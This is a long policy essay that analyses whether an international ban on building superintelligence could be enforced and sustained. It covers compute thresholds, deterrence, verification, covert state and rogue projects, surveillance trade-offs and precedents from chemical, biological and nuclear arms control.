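Hendrycks and Khoja's case for sabotage depends largely on advanced AI still needing huge data centres. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Neither threat would do much to deter a project with 16 chips in an office, because an attacker who could find the office could probably have it raided instead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think carefully designed deterrence could help to avoid a race, but accept that technological progress may make such deterrence temporary.

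Past attacks on nuclear sites suggest that bombing a facility is more likely to stop a programme that depends on it. Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Israel also bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources in 2011 that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and better-hidden weapons programme that did not depend on the reactor. A government that lost an AI data centre could similarly move its research to smaller sites once it had methods that worked there.

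MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other states could see these activities and disrupt them long before anyone came close to superintelligence. While chips are scarce, this would be clearly better than waiting for automated research. But it is a compute limit backed by force, so it would stop working for the same reason as any other compute limit. In a discussion below Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralised, so that each could still disrupt the other's. But a state planning to cheat could keep a few hundred chips elsewhere.

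Even if there were no facility to attack, governments could threaten the violating state's trade, its leaders' assets or its armed forces. Military theorists call this *deterrence by punishment*, as opposed to *deterrence by denial*, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail. Punishment remains possible however little compute a project needs, but it carries a greater risk of escalation than denial does. Other governments would also have to prove who was responsible. If ten people built a superintelligence in a Shanghai flat, the Chinese government might truthfully say it hadn't known about them.

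Other states could instead hold each government responsible for policing its own territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 did this in 2004 by requiring every country to pass and enforce laws against private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to look for violators. But it would be hard to justify punishing a country because its police had missed one small office. Few governments would go to war over a suspicion about 16 chips after the claims about Iraq's weapons turned out to be false.

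States could also threaten to resume their own AI development. In Gan's model, the leader does not have to find the follower's hidden chips, because it can respond by using its own. States could therefore still make this threat if there were no large targets left to attack. But carrying it out would end the ban and start the race that the ban was meant to prevent, and a government that feared superintelligence enough to ban it might refuse to take that step. When Gan replaced the assumed risks with those from the scenario the model is based on, in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after catching the follower. Its threat became believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous.

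### Who would go ahead anyway?

People who think the danger is real have a reason to obey a ban even without a threat of punishment. Suppose someone values success at 100 and a catastrophe at minus 1,000. If he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, building a superintelligence has an expected value of minus 10, so he doesn't build it. If he puts the chance at 1%, the expected value is 89. The law therefore mainly has to deter the people who expect to gain the most, some of whom will be those who most underestimate the risk. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When many groups can each take a dangerous step alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. More groups could take that step as the compute requirement fell.

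The threat of prison can still deter someone who is optimistic about superintelligence and wants to get rich. It is less likely to deter someone who believes that superintelligence would cure his child's disease, or that he has a duty to create it. For such people, evidence about the danger might be a stronger deterrent than a longer prison sentence.

Fear of a rival is harder to overcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs as people who favour a race see them. Each country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other does. On these numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival chooses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the numbers, because the winner of a race could lose control of its AI or provoke a war, and they think it implausible that a rival is certain to race. But a government acts on what it believes, and company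 executives or military advisers who want to continue may encourage it to believe the worst about its rival.

Under Gan's payoffs, if both countries are equally easy to catch, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government from cheating when it is sure that its rival is complying. The chance needed rises only to 42% if the government thinks its rival is as likely as not to be cheating already, and to 74% if it is 90% sure. A government that is certain its rival is cheating gains nothing by waiting, however good the monitoring is. An agreement could therefore survive a fair amount of mistrust, but not a conviction on either side that the other was about to succeed. While dangerous projects need large data centres, inspectors can calm that fear by showing that a rival has none. Once a few hidden chips are enough, even a government that is complying cannot prove that it is.

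## Could any combination of these measures keep a ban in force?

Anything that delays the day when a few hidden chips are enough to build superintelligence helps keep a ban in force. Enforcing the ban after that day mostly takes different measures.

Restrictions on research, controls on publication, protection of training data and limits on chipmaking all gain time by slowing the fall in R, the compute that superintelligence requires, or the rise in V, the most compute a violator can use undetected. Whistleblower schemes, intelligence agencies, inspections and prison sentences enforce the ban, because they act on people who are already breaking it. A few measures both gain time and enforce the ban. For example, interviews with researchers might uncover an illegal optimiser this year and an illegal training run in 20 years.

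Research restrictions help most before R falls to V. Until then, a forbidden discovery brings superintelligence closer, but nobody can yet build it in secret. Even if the authorities took years to catch the discoverer, they could still have lost only part of the margin between R and V. Once R is below V, a violator could use a discovery in a training run immediately. Restrictions would still keep some people from learning the method, but they could no longer ensure that the necessary chips were hard to hide.

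### How much delay could a ban buy?

In the earlier example, the compute limit lasts 8.4 years. Cutting research effort to a tenth, the top of Scher's guess, would extend that to 84 years if progress slowed in proportion, or to about 27 years if progress slowed only to 32% of its old pace.

Both figures are based on the assumptions that effort stays low for the whole period, that AI systems do not replace the missing researchers, and that chips stop improving. The table drops the last assumption. In it, a violator has a fixed budget for chips, and the number of operations each dollar buys doubles every two years.

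| Pace of progress in methods | Years until R reaches V if chips stop improving | Years if chips keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| 32% of the old pace | 27 | 13 |
| 10% of the old pace | 84 | 20 |
| None at all | Never | 27 |

If chips kept improving, even a complete stop to progress in methods would gain only 27 years. So a long ban would depend on the MIRI draft's restrictions on chip design and manufacturing as much as on its restrictions on algorithms.

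Stopping chip production could even make V fall. MIRI expects the stock of AI chips in countries outside an agreement to shrink over time, because chips break down with use and the coalition would block replacements. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant thought most AI chips would fail after about five years of use. If only half of a violator's chips failed every five years, V would fall by 13% a year. With methods improving at a tenth of their old pace, R would fall by only about 10% a year, so it would never reach V. This is the best case for a lasting ban, but a violator could defeat it by keeping spare chips switched off or adapting chips made for video games.

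The 84 years also assume that the violator has only 16 hidden chips. With 1,000 chips and the same slowdown, the figure falls to 46 years. The AI Futures Project's Plan A considers a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 3×10²⁸ FLOP in two years, three times what superintelligence requires in the example. If a state had hidden that many chips, the limit would have failed before the ban began. The 10²⁸ figure is only an illustration, but the comparison shows that finding hidden chips at the outset could matter more than anything governments did later to slow research.

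Sudden discoveries make the date hard to predict. Another advance the size of the transformer would equal 1.8 years of progress at the old pace, or 18 years at a tenth of that pace, and would cut the 84 years to 66. Five such discoveries would use up the whole margin even without any ordinary progress. On the larger estimate of the transformer's benefit, a 352-fold saving, one such discovery would remove 53 years. The threefold average already includes the transformer, so the 84 years allow for some jumps, but inspectors cannot tell from an average whether the next one will come in year 2 or year 60.

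Delaying the start would shorten a ban for the same reason. A year of progress at full speed uses up as much of the margin as ten years at a tenth of the speed, so a ban that began four years later would last 44 years instead of 84. If AI systems have already sped up research as much as the earlier calculation from METR's estimate suggested, each year of delay would shorten the ban by 28 years. These numbers are not forecasts, but they explain why MIRI wants to start building a coalition now, before most governments are ready to sign anything.

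### What would still work after the limit fails?

Once 16 hidden chips were enough to break the ban, enforcement would depend on finding violators and deterring people from trying. Seventeen of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue would do little against hidden violators, because they apply to organisations that have declared themselves or to chips that inspectors already monitor. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each kind of measure would work at that stage against the three kinds of violator.

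| Measure | Secret state project | Established company | Rogue researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on research and publication | Weak: the state can promise its scientists immunity | Strong: investors and most staff would leave | Moderate: most people would obey, but a committed few would carry on |
| Interviews and job tracking | Moderate: missing specialists attract attention, but the state can coach those who stay | Strong: inspectors know whom to question | Weak: inspectors may never have heard of them |
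| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Moderate: insiders have exposed such projects before, but guards can isolate them | Strong: many employees would know, and they can resign | Weak: a few friends may never talk |
| Intelligence and inspections | Moderate: rivals already spy on each other, but the state can block a visit | Strong: police can seize records with a warrant | Weak: they leave little to intercept and give police no reason to search |
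| Code review and resident auditors | None: the project submits no code | Strong, unless managers hide a project from the reviewers | None: they submit no code |
| Controls on models and data | Weak: the state can steal them or make its own | Strong: the company's own servers can enforce them | Moderate until someone publishes a capable model, then almost none |
| Punishment | Weak: only other states can impose it | Strong: executives fear prison and owners fear dissolution | Moderate against people who want money, weak against believers |

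Governments could probably keep established companies under control for as long as they wanted to. That would achieve a lot, because companies do most of today's frontier research. It would also stop the people with the most money and experience from trying to build superintelligence.

Enforcing the ban against a secret state project would depend on an insider revealing it or a foreign intelligence agency intercepting its communications. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years, and a state AI project could be far smaller. Hardly any measure would work well against rogue researchers. The main protection would be that they do not know how to build a superintelligence, and limits on research and publication would need to have kept it that way for decades beforehand. This is another reason to put most of the effort into delay, since even an undetected group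 cannot learn a method from others if nobody has discovered it.

### Why would the safeguards fail together?

Suppose five of these measures each have a 40% chance of stopping a project. If they worked independently, all five would fail only 8% of the time. Even then, with 20 separate attempts over the decades, there would be an 80% chance that at least one succeeded.

A single event could weaken most of the measures at once, so their failures would not be independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an event that lowers each measure's chance of success from 40% to 10%. All five would then fail 18% of the time instead of 8%, and about two-thirds of those failures would happen when the event occurred. Adding a sixth measure with the same weakness would lower the chance that all the measures fail to 14%. Halving the chance of the event instead would lower it to 13%.

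Automated research is the most likely event of this kind, because whistleblower schemes, interviews and job tracking all depend on a project needing people. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, partly because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems that design the experiments.

A leaked model that could replace the missing researchers would also cut the delay short. If it leaked ten years into the 84-year slowdown and progress returned to its old pace, the remaining 74 years would shrink to about 7. A government would have only that long to find another way to enforce the ban.

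A great power that broke the agreement could do as much damage. If China or the United States left, it could refuse inspections, give prohibited researchers a safe place to work, and stop policing its own companies. MIRI thinks even a few researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement could add disproportionately to that country's abilities. Under MIRI's draft, a departing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, but it would be hard to make a superpower do this. Other members might then join the race themselves because they believed they could not stop the superpower's project.

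Forethought describes how one country's cheating could defeat several safeguards in Plan A. The plan would put nearly all American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and nearly all Chinese ones in Canada, within America's reach. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If one country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

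But a cheater could tamper with the monitoring equipment, disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, and copy its models elsewhere before an attack. Forethought also doubts that the other country would attack. If it destroyed the cheater's data centres, it would probably lose its own, whereas if it joined the race, both countries would keep theirs. The threat of attack therefore works only if both governments still believe, years after they signed, that a race would be catastrophic.

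A public leak would weaken the ban everywhere. If someone posted working code for a method that needed only 16 chips, governments could no longer keep the method from rogue researchers, and they would have far more people to watch. Police could arrest whoever posted the code, but people who had already downloaded it would still have copies.

If an inspection fails to expose a project, inspectors can try again. If each visit has a 30% chance of exposing it, and the visits are independent, five visits have an 83% chance. But a leak can't be reversed by improving security afterward. If a dangerous method has a 1% chance of leaking each year, there is about a 40% chance that it will leak within 50 years. Governments should therefore spend more on protecting methods and model weights than the low yearly risk alone would seem to justify. They can tolerate fairly unreliable inspections if the visits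 are frequent, but doing so would be dangerous if a project could finish between two visits.

### How long do people think a ban could last?

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, while dangerous training still needs thousands of chips. It would have to cover everyone, since they estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They concede that keeping the agreement going as long as necessary "may not be practical".

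Countries outside the coalition could weaken the ban more slowly. MIRI accepts that they might improve algorithms until the coalition's advantage in chips no longer mattered, though it thinks a state with little compute would need many years to do this. That estimate depends on how much such a state could learn from small experiments, and Barnett's study of past innovations suggests a different answer from the one by Gundlach and colleagues.

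Some participants in online debates about AI policy think a ban could last much longer without harsh measures. They argue that progress in chips and algorithms happens because people pay for it, so governments can stop it. If chips were becoming so powerful that only total surveillance could enforce a ban, governments could forbid better chips. One of them expected it to take more than a century to reach that point. He thought independent researchers would not get far without industrial investment, and that social stigma would help discourage that investment. He would also make expensive AI chips run only approved software, as games consoles already do.

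The optimist's arithmetic holds if both kinds of progress stop, because R then never reaches V. His critics doubt that governments could stop the early, theoretical part of the work. One compared it with nuclear physics, where scientists may freely study new kinds of laser even though one of them might someday make it much cheaper to enrich uranium. Officials would step in if someone built an enrichment machine. In AI, the step from an idea to a working system could be much shorter, and the people taking it might need only ordinary computers. The optimist agreed that a sudden breakthrough in efficiency was the main uncertainty in his argument. Neither side has good evidence on how likely such a breakthrough is, since nobody has watched a field of research continue without money or large experiments.

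Others think better technology makes any ban temporary. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, argues that two rivals who distrust each other can no longer make a deal once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because either could hide a few machines. He thinks governments could slow this trend cheaply, but that stopping it might take measures that look authoritarian or hold back the whole economy.

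He gives two further reasons for a deadline. The first is that agreements between rivals break down. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired three years later. The second is the risk of a covert project. By the plan's estimates, about 1.5% of existing chips would escape the search, and a covert project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both dangers would exist even if algorithms never improved again.

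Plan A therefore aims only to delay superintelligence until about 2040. According to Axios, it assumes that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the plan as prohibiting the very rapid progress that automated research could bring, so that AI advances at something closer to its historic pace. One author guesses that such a deal has a 35 to 40% chance of dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years. If the risk stayed constant, the deal would have roughly a 15% chance of lasting 20 years. He thinks a complete halt would probably be even more fragile, because it would forgo better AI that could help stabilise the deal, though he is unsure.

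On his numbers, politics would probably end a ban long before the 84 years were up, so it matters how much delay would remain after the ban collapsed. Destroying the chip factories would cause a much longer delay than a law against research, since researchers could resume work as soon as the law ended. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic proposed dismantling the factories, the machines that equip them and a large share of existing chips. He estimated that if the agreement then failed, countries would still need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. Daniel Kokotajlo's team considers this a serious alternative, but it would make any surviving hidden chips more valuable. A state with 100,000 of them would gain little advantage while data centres were common, but might gain a great deal if the rest of the world had given them up.

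Plan A would instead keep building chips. It estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make a burst of automated research run about five times faster. Forethought calculates that progress that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Forethought would rather start by freezing hardware and improving software slowly, because governments can add chips later more easily than they can persuade owners to destroy them. But better software would leak to covert projects more readily than chips would, and each leak would lower R. A complete ban could avoid this choice by stopping both hardware and software progress, but only if it began before small stocks of chips became dangerous.

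Scher and colleagues foresee a point at which leaders can no longer tell whether the ban still protects them. The leaders would then have to weigh the chance that a secret project was about to build a superintelligence against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building one themselves. The less compute a project needed, the less evidence they would have for that decision.

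## Could such a regime be tolerated and sustained for decades?

A ban could end long before leaders faced that choice if voters or officials stopped tolerating it. Once a few chips are enough to build a superintelligence, enforcing the ban means watching large numbers of people who have done nothing wrong. Philosophers were debating whether anything could justify such surveillance before anyone had drafted a ban on superintelligence.

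### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because their materials are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. For technologies like that, his argument has five steps:

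1. If technology keeps developing, someone will eventually discover an easy way for a small group to devastate civilisation. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.
2. A few people would use it, even at great cost to themselves.
3. Milder measures would not stop all of them. Other scientists would rediscover a secret, nobody can recall common materials, and some people don't fear punishment.
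4. The police would therefore have to watch everyone closely enough to step in before an attack.
5. Every country would have to do this, because a single lax one could give attackers a base. Some global authority would need the power to make governments comply.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says his argument gives only one reason for more surveillance and global governance, and he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against them.

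To show what the fourth step might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Governments would have to build the system in advance, since it would take years and they might have only days to respond to a dangerous discovery. Bostrom admits that even an unused system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate, and showing officials only the information they needed.

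The third step does not yet apply to superintelligence, because governments can control the chips as long as dangerous training needs a large data centre. If a handful of chips became enough, the argument would be stronger than it is for bombs, because the second step would no longer require anyone who wanted to cause harm, since an optimist who expected to cure cancer could cause it by mistake.

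Bostrom expects people to accept drastic surveillance after attackers have destroyed a few cities, but doubts that they would accept it without such clear evidence. Public support for enforcing a ban on superintelligence would be harder to win, because a superintelligence that escaped human control might leave nobody alive to learn from the first disaster.

### The risk of permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government set up to prevent catastrophes could be worse than the catastrophes. On Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He had argued on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the state must let its future leaders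 learn from those countries or fall behind them, and what the leaders see abroad weakens their belief. A world government would have no freer countries to learn from or fall behind.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government's policy could not escape it by moving. A worldwide research ban would share this feature, because it works only if researchers have nowhere else to go. The MIRI draft would not create a world government, however, since the United States and China would remain rivals, each with a veto.

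80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that to become permanent, and not just last for decades, a tyranny would have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. 80,000 Hours expects most long-lasting totalitarian regimes to end eventually, though they would cause immense suffering first.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) fear that a "global security elite" could claim to speak for humanity while pursuing its own interests. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that might lead to harm later. Emergency powers against a risk can continue indefinitely because a risk has no obvious end, unlike an invasion. A ban on superintelligence would have this problem, since no government could ever announce that it had found and secured the last dangerous algorithm.

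Surveillance might also drive some people to violate the ban. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by Ćirković, names this possibility after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution turns her against humanity. A novel is weak evidence, but a covert project would need to recruit only a few of the researchers who resented being monitored. Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies in advance and identify the dangerous ones. In AI, such a map would also help violators find those technologies.

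### Would a ban concentrate more power than a race?

Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power in 2020 and now works at Anthropic, supports slowing AI down when safety requires it. But he warns, in an essay giving his own views, that an international slowdown could do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power.

Within one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft. This is much harder between rival countries. To judge whether the next American model was safe, an international body would need to know how it worked, and the American government would expect any Chinese staff to send that information home. Governments might avoid the problem by merging their projects, or the strongest country might impose its own rules on the others. Either arrangement could leave a single authority in control of the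 most powerful AI. Carlsmith also fears that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries.

A complete halt would avoid part of this problem, because governments would have no new models to approve and so would have less power over advanced AI. But they would still have to make sure that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, and the surveillance this required would give them more power over people. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed for high confidence would be much more frightening than controls on chips.

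Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more, in the hands of whoever controlled the superintelligence. They add that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research, so some of the necessary powers would not be new.

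Their reply is strongest if someone could control a superintelligence, but their main fear is that nobody could. In that case, the choice is between a risk of tyranny and a risk of extinction, and the risk of tyranny grows the longer the ban lasts. If there were a 0.2% chance each year that someone would turn the monitoring system into a permanent tyranny, the total risk would reach almost 10% after 50 years. Scher and colleagues call a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. People who think permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad as extinction could reasonably accept a ten-year ban, with a total risk of about 2%, but reject a 50-year ban.

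Even the most prominent supporters of a ban do not want it to be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer no. They expect that eventually researchers will find much more efficient methods or someone will get around the ban. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of technology forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They would oppose a permanent freeze even without such control, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

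### What has kept other bans alive?

The prohibition of chemical weapons is probably the most successful long-running ban on a weapon. Poison gas killed around 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and in 1925 governments agreed not to use it in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans possession, has 193 members, and none has left. By July 2023, they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

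Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention broke its rules. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. The convention survived because each attack left other countries able to respond. A ban on superintelligence might not survive one successful violation, because other countries might then be unable to respond.

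The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has nearly 190 members but no inspectors. Negotiators spent six years on a system of inspections before the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' trade secrets. Carlsmith compares the difficulty of checking AI research to the failure to detect the Soviet biological weapons programme. The treaty's survival is therefore good evidence that governments wanted to keep the ban, but not that they obeyed it.

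Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. Only North Korea has left, announcing its final withdrawal in January 2003. Most members have more to gain by staying, because the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would offer a similar bargain, giving members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

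Countries can also change their minds about a ban when the weapon starts to look useful. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines. Mines were as cruel as before, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had convinced these governments that they might need them.

Support for the ban on chemical weapons has lasted partly because people saw the harm in photographs of blinded soldiers and, later, dead children. Armies also gave up little, since gas is unreliable and troops can wear masks. Chemical companies accepted inspections because their industry helped design them to protect its secrets. A ban on superintelligence would begin with only the last of these advantages. Nobody has seen the harm, and many people expect enormous benefits. Inspecting large data centres could be as acceptable as inspecting chemical factories,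 but inspecting homes would not be.

### How would support change over time?

People would give up more each year as the AI they were allowed to use fell further behind the AI they might have had. A reply to Miotti in Persuasion argues that advanced AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by designing a vaccine that works against every dangerous virus. The MIRI draft would still allow specialised medical AI, so people would not lose all such benefits. But patients with incurable diseases would want to know whether a more capable system could have found a cure.

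Carlsmith offers a way to judge whether another year of delay is worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, at 0.1%. If a safe superintelligence would prevent both the deaths and the catastrophes, then for someone who cares only about people alive today, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the threshold is 0.1 points.

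Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of delay reduces the risk by 2 percentage points, and each later year reduces it by less. Delay stops being worthwhile after about nine years on the first view and 28 on the second. A 2026 paper by Bostrom, which Carlsmith discusses, assumes a yearly death risk of 2.5%. At that rate, someone who cared only about people alive today would not wait at all in this example. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high and that future generations should count for a great deal. He favours a delay of at least a few years, but his reasoning gives little support to continuing a ban once safety research has stopped making progress.

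Memory of the danger would fade over the decades. A successful ban prevents the disaster that would have proved it necessary, so the longer it works, the easier it becomes to believe that the danger was never real. At about 130 million births a year, some two-fifths of the people alive after 30 years would have been born since the ban began and would know the arguments for it only from history lessons.

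Enforcement would also become more intrusive. Even if a ban slowed progress to a tenth of its past rate, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one within about 25 years, and it would cover ordinary home computers 10 to 20 years after that. Inspectors would then be asking to see people's computers at about the time when the first generation that doesn't remember the ban's origins was taking over the government.

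Politicians would have many chances to abandon the ban. Forty years spans ten American presidential terms. If the United States had a 10% chance of leaving the agreement in each term, it would have a 35% chance of staying for all ten. At 2% a term, its chance of staying would be 82%. China could also leave the agreement.

### Should a ban say when it will end?

A permanent ban is simpler, because nobody can claim that the conditions for ending it have been met. But people would have to accept growing burdens with no prospect of relief. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no ban would be effective enough to prevent it forever. The main proposals differ on what should end a ban.

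| Proposal | What would end the ban | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Nothing: the ban is permanent | A later Congress could repeal it |
| October 2025 statement | Broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely, and strong public support | It names nobody to judge either condition |
| Scher and colleagues | Years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project | Researchers may need more capable AI to test their methods |
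| Carlsmith | No single end: developers may take each step once they show it is safe | Rivals would have to share secrets to check |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | People with greatly enhanced intelligence learn how to make the transition safely | It would probably take decades and raises ethical problems of its own |

Scher and colleagues say that world leaders might add conditions for lifting the ban, such as ones on unemployment and the concentration of power. Each extra condition would make the eventual system safer but prolong the ban, and some might never be met. Carlsmith would instead adjust the standards as circumstances changed. If secret projects were catching up, for example, it could be safer to let a careful project go ahead with weaker evidence of safety than to insist on proof and let a reckless one finish first.

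Conditions also give people a reason to exaggerate how safe superintelligence is. A company that expected to make a fortune from it would pay for research showing that it was safe, and a government that feared falling behind might welcome the findings. The judges would need to be independent of both companies and governments, and given Carlsmith's point about secrets, it would be hard to find judges whom both the United States and China trusted.

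The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers another model. It came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995, having seen how it worked, its members extended it indefinitely. A ban on superintelligence could also begin with a fixed term, though a firm end date would encourage companies and governments to prepare to race as soon as the ban expired.

Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date, as a way to stop institutions from becoming entrenched. Governments could apply them to the surveillance powers but not to the ban, so that legislators would have to justify the monitoring again every few years. This would be a good safeguard while inspectors could still rely on finding large data centres. Once a few chips were enough to build superintelligence, a legislature that let the powers lapse would be unable to enforce the ban.
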